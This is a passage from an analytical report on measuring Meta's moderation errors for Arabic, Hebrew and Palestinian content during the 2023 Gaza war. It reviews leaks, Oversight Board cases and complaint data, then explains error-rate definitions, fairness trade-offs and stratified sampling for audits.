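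The decisions confirm that Meta was enforcing its rules more aggressively, but not the newspaper's figures. They do not specify how far Meta lowered these thresholds, or refer to the 40% and 25% settings for comments or any separate treatment of Palestinians. Applying the change in every language did not guarantee equal effects, because lowering a threshold has no effect in a language that lacks a classifier for the relevant rule.

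The first case concerned a video filmed after a strike at or near Gaza City's Al-Shifa Hospital. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children. Meta's software removed it from Instagram under a rule against showing internal organs, then automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rule. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, Meta later could not tell whether any organs were visible. Meta restored the video behind a warning screen.

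The Board thought that the lower threshold might have contributed to this mistake, though a post with a high score might also have crossed the old threshold. The appeal matters more for an audit, because no person looked at the video before it was removed or during the appeal. If the same kind of software both removes a post and judges the appeal, an auditor who counts only successful appeals will miss the errors that the software repeats on appeal.

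In the other case, a Facebook user shared a video of Hamas gunmen taking a woman hostage and urged people to watch it to understand the attack. Meta's software removed the post because it matched footage Meta had put in a bank of banned videos. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* found that the removal followed Meta's rule at the time, which banned such footage even in posts that condemned the attack.

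Meta then relaxed the rule in stages. Around 20 October it began to allow hostage footage that people shared to condemn the attack, raise awareness, report news or call for the hostages' release. At first this applied only to accounts in its cross-check programme, which gives selected users' posts extra human review. Meta extended the exception to everyone on 16 November, but only for new posts, and did not announce it until 5 December. On 25 October, the same video with the same caption could therefore stay up on a cross-check account but broke the rules on an ordinary one. An auditor would need to know the type of account as well as the date.

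Meta limited the damage to accounts by withholding the strikes that normally follow when its software removes a video that matches one in a bank. The Board welcomed this but said it did not go far enough to protect people sharing information about possible war crimes.

Meta also took two public steps. It lowered the threshold at which it stopped recommending potentially violating content, BNN Bloomberg reported. According to NDTV, Meta on 18 October temporarily let only friends and established followers comment on new public Facebook posts by people in the region.

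| Measure in October 2023 | Where it applied | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding Instagram comments at a score of 40%, and later at 25% for Palestinians | Five countries and territories | A leak; Meta later confirmed tougher moderation of Palestinians' comments |
| Removing content at lower scores, which Meta did not disclose | Israel and Gaza, all languages | Meta's answers to the Oversight Board |
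| Withholding recommendations at lower scores | Facebook and Instagram | Meta's public statement |
| Limiting who could comment | New public Facebook posts from "the region" | Meta's public statement |

Meta had not restored its earlier removal thresholds by 11 December 2023. More than a year after the attack, it told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes from the start of the war, but did not say when. Without a public end date, outsiders cannot compare errors made under the lower thresholds with errors made afterwards, which would be one of the simplest ways to measure the effect of the change.

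### Precision scores and image banks

In October 2024, ARTICLE 19 and eleven other groups asked Meta how precise its Hebrew classifier was. Leaked documents had already suggested that Meta might not have a complete answer. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) drew on internal guidelines from that spring, which a former employee who had worked on content moderation shared with the newspaper.

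The documents describe an accuracy score called "policy precision", for which human experts grade how well decisions by moderators and software follow Meta's rules. Meta had this system for languages including English, Spanish, Arabic and Thai. For some Hebrew decisions, the documents called scoring "unfeasible" because of an "absence of translation". The former employee said Meta lacked reviewers with expertise in Hebrew, so it checked Hebrew decisions only on an ad hoc basis.

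Meta responded that it had "multiple systems in place" to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including evaluation by Hebrew speakers. That does not contradict the documents, since Meta could have had other checks without the score it used for Arabic. But results from different checks may not be comparable, so if the documents are right, Meta itself may have been unable to directly compare accuracy in Arabic and Hebrew for some decisions in spring 2024.

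The former employee thought this difference could lead to over-enforcement in Arabic. The documents only weakly support that, because regular checks should help Meta find and correct mistakes in Arabic. Irregular checks in Hebrew could leave both wrongful removals and missed violations undetected. The leaked documents do show that Meta was calculating accuracy scores for Arabic, which it has never published. Those scores could still hide a problem with Palestinian posts if Meta pools all Arabic dialects.

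A precision score also measures decisions against the existing rules, even when people dispute those rules. According to the same documents, moderators had to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but leave up "boycott Arab stores". Meta said it banned boycott calls based solely on religion and allowed those based on characteristics such as nationality, so "boycott Israeli shops" could stay up too. Nadim Nashif, 7amleh's director, objected that Israelis belong to one state while Arabs come from many countries.

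The former employee also said that colleagues had noticed images that did not belong in an image bank that Meta created after 7 October, but that there was "no process" for taking them out. Meta said it was "relatively easy" to remove an item that someone had added in error. The documents describe a slightly different problem. According to them, Meta had no process for removing groups of images that became acceptable after a policy decision, and this led to over-enforcement.

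The hostage footage shows why such a routine matters. Meta added videos of the kidnappings to a bank in October, but by mid-November it allowed many uses of them. Any copy still in a bank under the old instruction could have led the software to remove posts that Meta now allowed, including posts by hostages' families. The Guardian does not say whether this happened, but it does say that the faulty bank could cause over-enforcement on both sides of the conflict.

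### Two collections of complaints

In October 2023, Human Rights Watch asked the public for evidence of censorship. It posted the request in English and Arabic on Instagram, X and TikTok, and in Hebrew only on X. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports by email. Its researchers checked screenshots, notices from Meta and other evidence, and excluded posts that could count as incitement and claims they could not substantiate. Its report *Meta’s Broken Promises* (2023) analysed the remaining 1,050 cases.

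Of the 1,050 cases that Human Rights Watch collected, all but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians. The exception was a post that supported Israel and opposed a ceasefire until all the hostages were home. Human Rights Watch warned that this split did not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. People who supported Israel may have been less likely to see the request for evidence, or less willing to respond to an organisation that has accused Israel of serious crimes. The collection also provides very little evidence about errors in Arabic, because most of the posts were in English and only 27 were in Arabic, Danish, Dutch, French, German or Swedish.

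The cases are more useful for finding out what went wrong. Meta removed images of dead Palestinians under its rule against nudity, although the people in them were clothed. Hundreds of cases involved neutral mentions of Hamas. Meta cited spam most often as its reason, including for comments such as "Ceasefire Now" and "Free Palestine". An audit limited to the rules on terrorism and hate speech would miss those removals. In more than 300 cases, users had evidence that they could not appeal.

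Some of the 1,050 cases may not be errors in an auditor's sense. Human Rights Watch asked whether Meta had suppressed speech that human rights law protects, but Meta's rules at the time banned some of that speech, such as peaceful praise for a listed organisation.

7amleh has collected complaints for much longer, through an online form called the Palestinian Observatory of Digital Rights Violations. Cristiano (2026) analysed 3,520 of them in *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025*. They came from people who believed that Meta had wrongly penalised them on Facebook or Instagram between January 2021 and December 2025. Cristiano works at Utrecht University, and 7amleh supplied the data, helped with the analysis and published the results.

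Account suspensions made up 34% of the cases, other account restrictions 30% and removals of individual posts 25%. Cristiano could identify the rule that Meta had applied in only 1,144 cases, and 57% of those fell under the policy on dangerous organisations, but in the Human Rights Watch collection the most common reason was spam. The two groups received complaints from different people about different kinds of posts, so neither result shows which rule causes the most errors overall.

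Cristiano often could not check whether Meta had been wrong. Only 620 cases, or 18%, included screenshots of both the penalty and the post that led to it. Another 1,809 showed only the penalty, and the rest had no screenshots. There were also more cases than people or organisations affected, since one American advocacy group accounted for 12 complaints.

Meta's replies provide some independent confirmation. 7amleh appealed 2,828 of the cases through a special channel for raising problems with the company. Meta did not respond to about 48% of those appeals. It reversed its decision in 926 cases, roughly a third, usually without a clear explanation, and acknowledged 314 wrongful removals or restrictions. Those acknowledgements are the strongest evidence in the collection because they do not depend on the judgement of the user or of 7amleh.

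They also rose from about 1% of appeals before 7 October 2023 to more than a quarter afterwards. Cristiano concluded that Meta's moderation had become less accurate. Lower thresholds would make it less accurate, but Meta may also have reviewed appeals more carefully or become more willing to admit mistakes. Cristiano's separate figures for restored cases are harder to use because the counts for before and after the attack add up to 347, not the total of 926.

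Complaints averaged about 58 a month before the attack and 60 a month after it, even though Meta had lowered its thresholds and people were posting far more about the war. Human Rights Watch gathered more than a thousand cases in under two months. These totals probably depend on who hears about a complaint form and has the time and internet access to use it as much as on how often Meta makes mistakes.

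Even a handful of complaints can help identify a bad moderation rule, as with the word *shaheed*, which often translates as "martyr". Palestinians use it for civilians killed in the conflict as well as for fighters. Meta had treated it as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous people, but agreed to end that blanket approach in July 2024 after the Oversight Board criticised it. Cristiano found 17 complaints that involved the word, and fewer after the change, but that is too few to measure the change's effect.

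### Why complaints cannot give an error rate

Both collections count reported mistakes, but neither has a total to divide them by, such as all of Meta's removals or all the posts that broke no rule. 1,050 known wrongful removals would be more than a tenth of the total if Meta had removed 10,000 posts, but about one in 10,000 if it had removed 10 million.

Dividing the 1,050 cases by a removal total from another source does not give a reliable error rate. Meta removed 795,000 posts in the first days of the war, according to BNN Bloomberg's headline, which would put the rate at 0.13%. But the cases continued until late November, came from more than 60 countries and included account restrictions as well as removals. They also left out everyone who had not written to Human Rights Watch, so the count of mistakes was incomplete.

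Comparing two groups' complaints can be just as misleading. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 10,000 posts in each of two languages. In the first, activists publicise a complaint form and 5% of the people affected use it, producing 500 complaints. In the second, few people know about the form and only 0.1% use it, producing 10. The first language has fifty times as many complaints, although the platform made the same number of mistakes in both.

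7amleh's *New Research Reveals Systematic Suppression of Palestinian Digital Content Across Meta Platforms* (2026) nevertheless presented the 3,520 cases as evidence of systematic erasure. The cases show that similar mistakes recurred over five years, but Cristiano accepts, in discussing the study's limitations, that the data cannot show whether Meta is more likely to wrongly penalise Palestinian content than other content. The study also calls the pattern intentional, a claim that would require evidence about decisions inside Meta.

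### Engagement with Palestinian news pages

The BBC did have comparison groups. Its journalists measured engagement, meaning comments, reactions, shares and similar responses, on the Facebook pages of 20 prominent Palestinian news organisations. They compared the year before 7 October 2023 with the year after. People usually follow the news more closely during a war, but engagement with these pages fell by 77%. (A 77% figure in the Facebook Papers, internal documents leaked in 2021, is unrelated and concerns wrongful removals.)

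| Group of Facebook pages | Number of pages | Change in engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Palestinian news organisations | 20 | Down 77% |
| Israeli news organisations | 20 | Up nearly 37% |
| Arabic-language news organisations based elsewhere | 30 | Up nearly 100% |

The Israeli pages differed from the Palestinian ones in language, location and audience, so comparing only those two groups would leave many possible explanations. The third group, which included Al Jazeera and Sky News Arabia, helps to rule some out. Engagement with those pages nearly doubled, but it should have fallen too if Facebook had restricted Arabic posts in general or if Arabic speakers had lost interest in news. Something more specific than language therefore reduced engagement with the Palestinian pages.

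Reduced distribution by Facebook is a plausible cause. Palestine TV, which has 5.8 million followers, gave the BBC figures showing a 60% fall in the number of people who saw its posts. This is more direct evidence than engagement, because it includes people who saw a post but didn't react to it. However, the figures come from only one outlet, and the number of viewers would also fall if the outlet posted less.

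Other explanations remain. Meta told the BBC that pages posting exclusively about the war were more likely to lose engagement. The third group does not rule this out, because international broadcasters also cover many other subjects. Palestinian pages probably also carried more graphic footage and statements by Hamas, which could lead Meta to remove or demote their posts under its ordinary rules. Meta may have applied those rules correctly in some cases and mistakenly in others.

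The temporary limit on who could comment may also have reduced engagement, although it would not directly affect reactions or shares. Israeli pages also gained engagement despite being in the same region. Communications blackouts in Gaza cut off journalists and readers, and at least 137 Palestinian journalists had reportedly died there by the time of the BBC's report. These conditions could have reduced how much the outlets published, but they are a weaker explanation for Palestine TV and other outlets that operate from the West Bank. The BBC's published results do not adjust for how much each page posted.

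Meta acknowledged that it makes mistakes but called any suggestion that it deliberately suppressed a particular voice "unequivocally false". The engagement figures cannot show whether Meta intended to suppress anyone, and they are not error rates, because nobody judged whether the posts broke a rule. To separate the possible causes, an auditor would need the number of posts on each page, how many people saw each one, and Meta's records of which posts it demoted and why.

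The choice of groups can also hide a problem. If all 50 Arabic-language pages had started with the same amount of engagement, pooling the Palestinian pages with the others would show an overall rise of about 29%, not far below the 37% for the Israeli pages. Comparing only Arabic with Hebrew would have hidden the steep fall in engagement with Palestinian news.

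## Choosing the groups and the error rate to compare

The BBC's journalists would have missed the fall in engagement with Palestinian news if they had pooled every Arabic-language page. An auditor who measures error rates likewise has to choose which posts to group together, and also what to divide the errors by. Either choice can make a gap between groups appear or disappear, even though the platform's decisions stay the same.

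### Language, dialect, location and nationality

Discussions of moderation errors often treat "Arabic" and "Palestinian" as interchangeable. Meta's Arabic hostile speech classifier covered Israelis who posted in Arabic, and about a fifth of Israel's citizens are Arab. It did not cover Palestinians when they posted in English. The Intercept (2022) nonetheless described the classifier as screening that Palestinian users faced and Israeli users did not.

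Comparing languages is the right way to find a weak or missing classifier, or a shortage of reviewers. It requires a language label for every post, but some posts mix languages and others, such as a comment made up of three flag emojis, have none. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes how people in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia mix Arabic with French in one sentence. If a platform's software labels such posts as French, the Arabic figures will omit them, even though they may well be the posts that an Arabic classifier handles worst.

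Comparing dialects can expose errors that an average for all Arabic hides. The word *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia, yet Elswah found that platforms expect moderators to judge posts from any Arab country. In the leaked Facebook documents, the Associated Press found a report that reviewers had wrongly flagged a set of posts in Egyptian dialect 90% of the time. Another document described reviewers' knowledge of Iraqi dialect as "close to non-existent". If a platform wrongly removes 5% of innocent posts in one dialect and 0.5% in the others, and the first dialect makes up a tenth of innocent Arabic posts, the overall Arabic rate is 0.95%, which is slightly better than a Hebrew rate of 1%.

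Dialect labels may not exist in older records. Facebook had no system for matching posts to reviewers by dialect when the documents leaked in 2021, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in California, and Meta launched one only in November 2024. Native speakers would have to agree on a list of dialects and then label earlier posts by hand. Elswah notes that some researchers divide spoken Arabic into five families, while others use only two, Middle Eastern and North African. The two-family division puts Palestinian and Iraqi posts in the same category.

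Location matters when a platform changes its settings for a territory. The 25% threshold of October 2023 applied to people in the Palestinian territories, not to Arabic comments in general. Comparing all Arabic comments with all Hebrew ones would have diluted the measured effect, because most Arabic speakers live elsewhere, and would have left out English comments from Ramallah. To detect the effect, an auditor needs the location that the platform assigned to each author at the time, even if it was wrong, because that location determined the threshold.

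Complaints of discrimination usually concern a people. Palestinians live in Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and many other countries, and post in several languages, so only a comparison by nationality could measure the whole burden on them. The data for this comparison are the hardest to get. Users don't normally tell a platform their nationality. Software could guess it, but it would make mistakes, and the resulting list of accounts could endanger people in a war. Volunteers could state their nationality and share their moderation records, but they may have had unusually bad experiences.

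A content creator in Morocco told Elswah that about 20,000 people usually watched their Instagram stories, but barely 1,000 did when the stories mentioned Palestine. If moderation caused that drop, the effect depended on the topic, and auditors using only the four groupings would miss it. They therefore also need to label posts by topic.

Recording each post's language, dialect and location lets an auditor compare groups that differ mainly in one of them. For example, an auditor can compare Arabic and Hebrew posts from Haifa, or Arabic posts from Haifa and Ramallah, which are close in dialect but come from places where different settings may apply. BSR examined Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel or Palestine but published no separate results for the two places, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap between the languages came from language and how much from location.

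### Five ways to count the errors

Once the groups are settled, an auditor can express the errors in at least five ways, each useful to different people.

| Measure | Question it answers | Who most needs the answer | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | How often does the platform remove a post that breaks no rule? | People who post within the rules | Samples of removed posts and of posts left up |
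| False discovery rate | When the platform removes a post, how often is it wrong? | Users deciding whether to appeal, and staff who handle appeals | A sample of removed posts |
| Wrongful removals per user | How many legitimate posts does an average member of the group lose? | The affected community | A sample of removed posts and a count of users |
| Wrongful removals weighted by views | How much legitimate content do audiences lose? | Readers and viewers | A sample of removed posts and an estimate of lost views |
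| False negative rate | What share of rule-breaking posts stays up? | People whom those posts threaten | Samples of removed posts and of posts left up |

The false discovery rate is the easiest to measure because the auditor only has to review content the platform acted on. Meta's published precision figures come from samples of this kind of content. Academics who collect deleted posts also have no sample of what was left up. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook deleted during the conflict, can help show how many deletions Arabic speakers consider wrong, but not how likely Facebook was to delete an innocent post, because that also depends on how many innocent posts it left up.

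BSR's comparison is based on wrongful removals per user, a rate that rises when people post more and falls when they are afraid to post. More than 62% of the users Elswah surveyed worried that platforms would remove their posts, and people in her focus groups said they "think twice" before creating anything. If frightened users post less, each loses fewer legitimate posts, even though the platform treats what they do post just as harshly. A survey can roughly estimate this measure without a platform's help. About 41% of 110 respondents told Elswah that a platform had removed or restricted their content at some point, but that figure includes justified removals and counts a person who lost one post the same as a person who lost fifty.

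Weighting errors by views shows the damage when a platform silences a large news page. It can also cover demotion, because a demoted post stays up but loses viewers. But an auditor has to estimate how many people would otherwise have seen the post, perhaps from the author's usual audience. By that estimate, the creator in Morocco lost 95% of the expected viewers, though some followers may have chosen to skip those stories. The measure also gives almost no weight to a message that a family in Gaza posts for forty relatives, so it is a poor substitute for counting posts.

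The people most at risk from false negatives often don't speak the language of the missed posts. Missed incitement in Hebrew can endanger Palestinians, and missed incitement in Arabic can endanger Israelis. Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group, found that more than half of the serious hate speech it identified on Facebook in Myanmar targeted the Rohingya minority. When measuring false negative rates, auditors should therefore group posts by target as well as by language. Meta dropped its work on the prevalence of hate speech by target, so auditors would have to label the targets themselves.

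The choice of denominator can hide most of the posts that moderation misses. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress in 2020 that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found. Its researchers estimated that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech on Facebook, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Both figures could be accurate, because the first excludes hate speech that Facebook never found.

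### The 77% figure

The most widely repeated error rate for Arabic comes from the same leak. An Associated Press story that MPR News carried says Facebook's moderators "flag inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77 percent of the time". The AP was paraphrasing an internal report, and it attributed the errors to human reviewers.

Other accounts attribute the mistakes to software. EFF wrote that Meta's algorithms "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". Lien and Vishwanath wrote in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* that algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic "misclassified content 77% of the time in the MENA region" (the Middle East and North Africa). The accounts differ on who made the mistakes and whether the posts were deleted or only flagged. "Misclassified" could also include terrorist posts that the software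 missed.

The 77% figure is far more likely to be a false discovery rate, meaning that 77 of every 100 Arabic posts flagged as terrorism were harmless. Staff could calculate that easily by rechecking a sample of flagged posts. Taken literally, the first two sentences describe a false positive rate, meaning that Facebook treated 77 of every 100 harmless Arabic posts as terrorism. That can't be right, because Arabic was Facebook's third most common language, and its millions of users would hardly have stayed on a platform that flagged three-quarters of their harmless posts.

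A false positive rate of 77% would mean hundreds of times more harmless posts flagged than if 77% of flags were wrong. In a hypothetical set of a million Arabic posts, 1,000 promote terrorism and Facebook flags 800 of those. If 77% of all its flags are wrong, it also flags about 2,680 harmless posts, or 0.27% of the harmless total. If its false positive rate is 77%, it flags about 769,000 harmless posts.

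A third possibility is that the report measured how often moderators wrongly judged harmless posts to break the rules, counting only the posts they reviewed. This would technically be a false positive rate, but moderators see mainly posts that software or users have already flagged, so it would cover only a small set that looks unusually suspicious. We could still infer little from it about how likely an ordinary Arabic post is to be wrongly judged a violation.

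The figure describes a serious failure on any of these readings, but it isn't evidence of a gap between Arabic and Hebrew, because none of the three accounts gives an equivalent figure for Hebrew. The same is true of another figure in the documents, that Facebook had erred in nearly half of the appealed Arabic takedowns. That figure covers only takedowns that were appealed, and people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

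### Why the rates cannot all match

Even if each language had its own figure, false discovery rates would be hard to compare because they depend on prevalence. Making them equal would create a different gap between the languages. In the table, two languages each have 100,000 posts and the same error rates as in the earlier examples, but prevalence is 1% in language A and 5% in language B. In the last column, the platform has changed how it treats B so that the same share of removals is wrong in both languages.

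| | Language A | Language B | Language B with A's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Correct removals | 800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 990 | 950 | 4,950 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 5.2% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 55% | 19% | 55% |

With the original settings, an innocent post is equally likely to be removed in either language. Matching the false discovery rates while still catching 80% of violations would mean removing more than five times as many innocent posts in B. Their authors would lose those posts because other people writing in B had broken the rules more often.

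Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the equation behind this. Let p be prevalence, FPR the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate and PPV the precision (short for "positive predictive value"). Out of N posts, the platform correctly removes (1 − FNR) × p × N and wrongly removes FPR × (1 − p) × N. The ratio of wrongful to correct removals is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal gives

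FPR × (1 − p) ÷ [(1 − FNR) × p] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two languages have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are identical. The false positive rates are then proportional to p/(1 − p), which is about 0.010 in language A and 0.053 in language B. The main exception is a platform that never removes an innocent post, which has 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero in both languages.

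By the same equation, a system with the error rates in the table, 1% and 20%, would be wrong in 77% of its removals if about 0.37% of posts broke the rule. Terrorist content could easily be rarer than that, so a high false discovery rate does not by itself show that a classifier is unusually bad at Arabic.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates were the same for both groups, that difference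 alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

A similar conflict exists before a platform sets any threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that a fair score might meet. Applied to moderation, the first is calibration: of the posts that score 0.7, 70% should break the rule in each language. The second is that innocent posts should have the same average score in both languages, and the third is that violating posts should too. They proved that a score can meet all three only if the same share of posts breaks the rule in both languages or the score predicts perfectly.

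The three conditions conflict because calibration makes the average score in a language equal to its prevalence, p. If violating posts have an average score of v and innocent posts an average of w, then p = pv + (1 − p)w, which rearranges to w/(1 − v) = p/(1 − p). If v and w are the same in both languages, prevalence must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where v = 1 and w = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to human judgement as well as software, so hiring more reviewers or replacing classifiers with language models would not remove the conflict unless those reviewers or models made almost no mistakes.

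Meta's published figures can't be used in Chouldechova's equation to calculate the false positive rate, because Meta's prevalence is a share of views and its precision comes from samples of content it acted on. All the terms in the equation have to count the same thing, for the same rule, language and period.

### Putting the false positive rate first

Since the error rates cannot all match across languages, an auditor has to decide which one matters most. For a complaint of over-enforcement, the false positive rate is the best choice. It lets the auditor compare how people who followed the rules were treated in each language, and it does not change merely because others using that language broke the rules more often.

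Chouldechova gives a further reason, based on punishment. Suppose a simple policy gives everyone above a threshold one penalty and everyone below it a lighter one. The average difference in punishment between innocent people in two groups then equals the gap between the penalties multiplied by the gap between the false positive rates. For example, if every removal brings a 30-day ban on livestreaming, and the false positive rate is 3% in one language and 1% in another, an innocent post in the first language leads to 0.6 more days of ban on average than one in the second, or 600 more days per thousand posts. Real penalties depend on earlier strikes, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

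The false positive rate has weaknesses even for this purpose. In a war, more innocent posts name Hamas or quote a threat to condemn it, so the rate can rise even if the classifier hasn't changed. The rate can also make a serious problem look trivial. In the example of a million posts, the same 2,680 mistakes could be reported as 0.27% or 77%. Auditors should therefore publish the number of wrongful removals as well.

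The more serious objection is that the false positive rate ignores missed incitement, so a platform can reduce it to zero by flagging nothing. In 2020, Facebook had no hate speech classifiers for Amharic or Oromo, according to TechCentral, a South African news site, so its automated moderation of hate speech in those languages would have had a perfect score on this measure.

Missed posts are also a substantial problem. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes a leaked estimate that Facebook acted on 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan, which implies a false negative rate of almost 99.8%, far above the 20% in the examples here. Facebook did better on the posts that Human Rights Myanmar identified, deleting more than half before the group intervened, but more than a third were still public a month later. The group counted only posts it had found itself, so its results are not a false negative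 rate for the country.

Auditors can meet the objection by reporting both the false positive and false negative rates for each group and rule, along with prevalence. Readers could then calculate precision with Chouldechova's equation. A language with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 95% would no longer look better than one with rates of 1% and 20%. Both errors can also be common in a single language. Elswah (2023), in *Does AI Understand Arabic?*, argues that Facebook's treatment of Arabic is "inconsistent", with some content over-moderated and other content left untouched. An auditor who published only one of the rates would miss one of these problems.

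The main error rate in an audit should match the complaint, such as the false positive rate if Arabic posts are being wrongly removed under the terrorism rules, or the false negative rate if hate speech in Amharic is being left up. Combining the two rates into a single score would require deciding how many wrongly removed posts are as harmful as one missed threat. The people whose posts are removed and the people being threatened are often on opposite sides of the war, so they are unlikely to agree on that number.

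## Drawing a sample that can reveal wrongful removals

To report both the false positive and the false negative rate, an auditor has to estimate how many of the posts the platform removed broke the rule, and how many of the posts it left up did. The auditor has people judge a random sample from each group, then scales up the results. This requires access to the platform's logs, because complaint archives and research datasets rarely include the totals needed to scale up.

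### Fixing what the sample covers

The auditor first writes down which posts and actions the audit covers. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, calls this a "slice": one policy area, market, language, part of the product, model version, enforcement route and period. A slice might be one week of public Arabic posts on Facebook from Israel and the Palestinian territories, with every automated removal under the terrorism rule. The auditor should define the slice before seeing any results, and the platform should not be allowed to change it later, since redrawing it can hide a bad result.

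The slice should follow a fixed set of posts until their appeals are resolved. In Meta's quarterly totals, a post appealed in March may not count as restored until April, so Meta's *Appealed content* (2022) warns against comparing appeals with restored posts from the same quarter. The auditor also needs the original decision on each post, because the log may now list a post as visible even though the platform took it down for two days before restoring it.

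The logs have to record every route to removal, including image banks and keyword blocklists. Meta says its precision estimate covers only "the majority of enforcement actions".

### A worked example

Suppose a slice contains 2,000,000 posts in one language and the platform removed 20,000 of them. The auditor draws 1,000 removed posts and 2,000 untouched posts at random. Reviewers decide that 300 of the removals were wrong and that 20 of the untouched posts broke the rule.

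| | Removed posts | Untouched posts |
|---|---|---|
| Total in the logs | 20,000 | 1,980,000 |
| Number reviewed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Platform's mistakes among those reviewed | 300 (30%) | 20 (1%) |
| Estimated mistakes in the whole group | 6,000 wrongful removals | 19,800 missed violations |
| Estimated innocent posts in the whole group | 6,000 | 1,960,200 |

The slice therefore has about 1,966,200 non-violating posts. The platform wrongly removed about 6,000 of them, a false positive rate of about 0.3% (6,000 ÷ 1,966,200). It also removed about 14,000 violating posts and missed 19,800, a false negative rate of about 59% (19,800 ÷ 33,800).

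Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and each group is a stratum. The auditor has to weight the reviews because each reviewed removal represents 20 posts, while each reviewed untouched post represents 990. Pooling the 3,000 reviews without weights would give 300 wrongful removals among 2,280 innocent posts, a false positive rate of 13%, which is more than forty times too high.

### Putting an interval around the rate

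A different 1,000 removals would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures how much a sampled share tends to vary, and for a share p from n posts it is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For the removals it is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 30%, from 27.2% to 32.8%. That corresponds to 5,430 to 6,570 wrongful removals and a false positive rate of 0.28% to 0.33%.

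The number of innocent posts is also an estimate, but it is uncertain by less than 1%, so it hardly affects the interval. To include both sources of uncertainty, the auditor can use a bootstrap. In each round, the auditor redraws 1,000 removals and 2,000 untouched posts from those already reviewed, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

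The false negative rate is much less certain because it depends on just 20 missed posts. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the simple formula gives intervals that are too narrow when a rate is close to 99%, as is the share of untouched posts without violations. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for rare events, puts the share of untouched posts with violations between 0.65% and 1.54%. The false negative rate could therefore be from about 48% to 69%.

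Neither interval allows for mistakes by the reviewers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this problem in its daily measurements. When violations are rare, innocent posts wrongly labeled as violations can outnumber the real ones, even if reviewers mislabel only a tiny share of innocent posts. If reviewers mislabeled 0.5% of innocent posts in the example, about ten of the 20 apparent misses would be reviewer errors. Correcting for them would cut the false negative rate from 59% to about 41% but leave the false positive rate almost unchanged.

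### How many posts to review

A comparison between languages needs a sample large enough to separate a real gap from chance. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical studies, gives a formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of posts per language. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the languages do not differ. The 0.842 gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With simple random samples, distinguishing a false positive rate of 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 innocent posts per language, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. The smaller rates are probably more realistic, since Meta puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content.

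Separate sampling requires far fewer reviews. A simple random sample of 3,000 posts from the worked example would include only about 30 removals, nine of them wrong. The other 2,970 reviews would go to posts the platform never removed. Matching the interval above with a simple random sample would take about 140,000 reviews.

The logs show exactly how many posts the platform removed, so the auditor only has to estimate what share of those removals was wrong. If two languages each had 2,000,000 posts and 20,000 removals, false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would mean that about 10% and 20% of removals were wrong. By the same formula, reviewing about 200 removals per language would be enough to distinguish the two rates. The auditor would still need posts that the platform did not remove to estimate the false negative rate.

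The auditor needs those 200 removals from each group being compared. With five dialects, a sample drawn in proportion to their size will contain very few removals from the smallest. When Meta has too few samples to calculate precision for a subset of removals, it uses the precision of the next broader category. An auditor who did this for a small language would give it the broader category's average error rate and hide the gap that the audit was meant to find.

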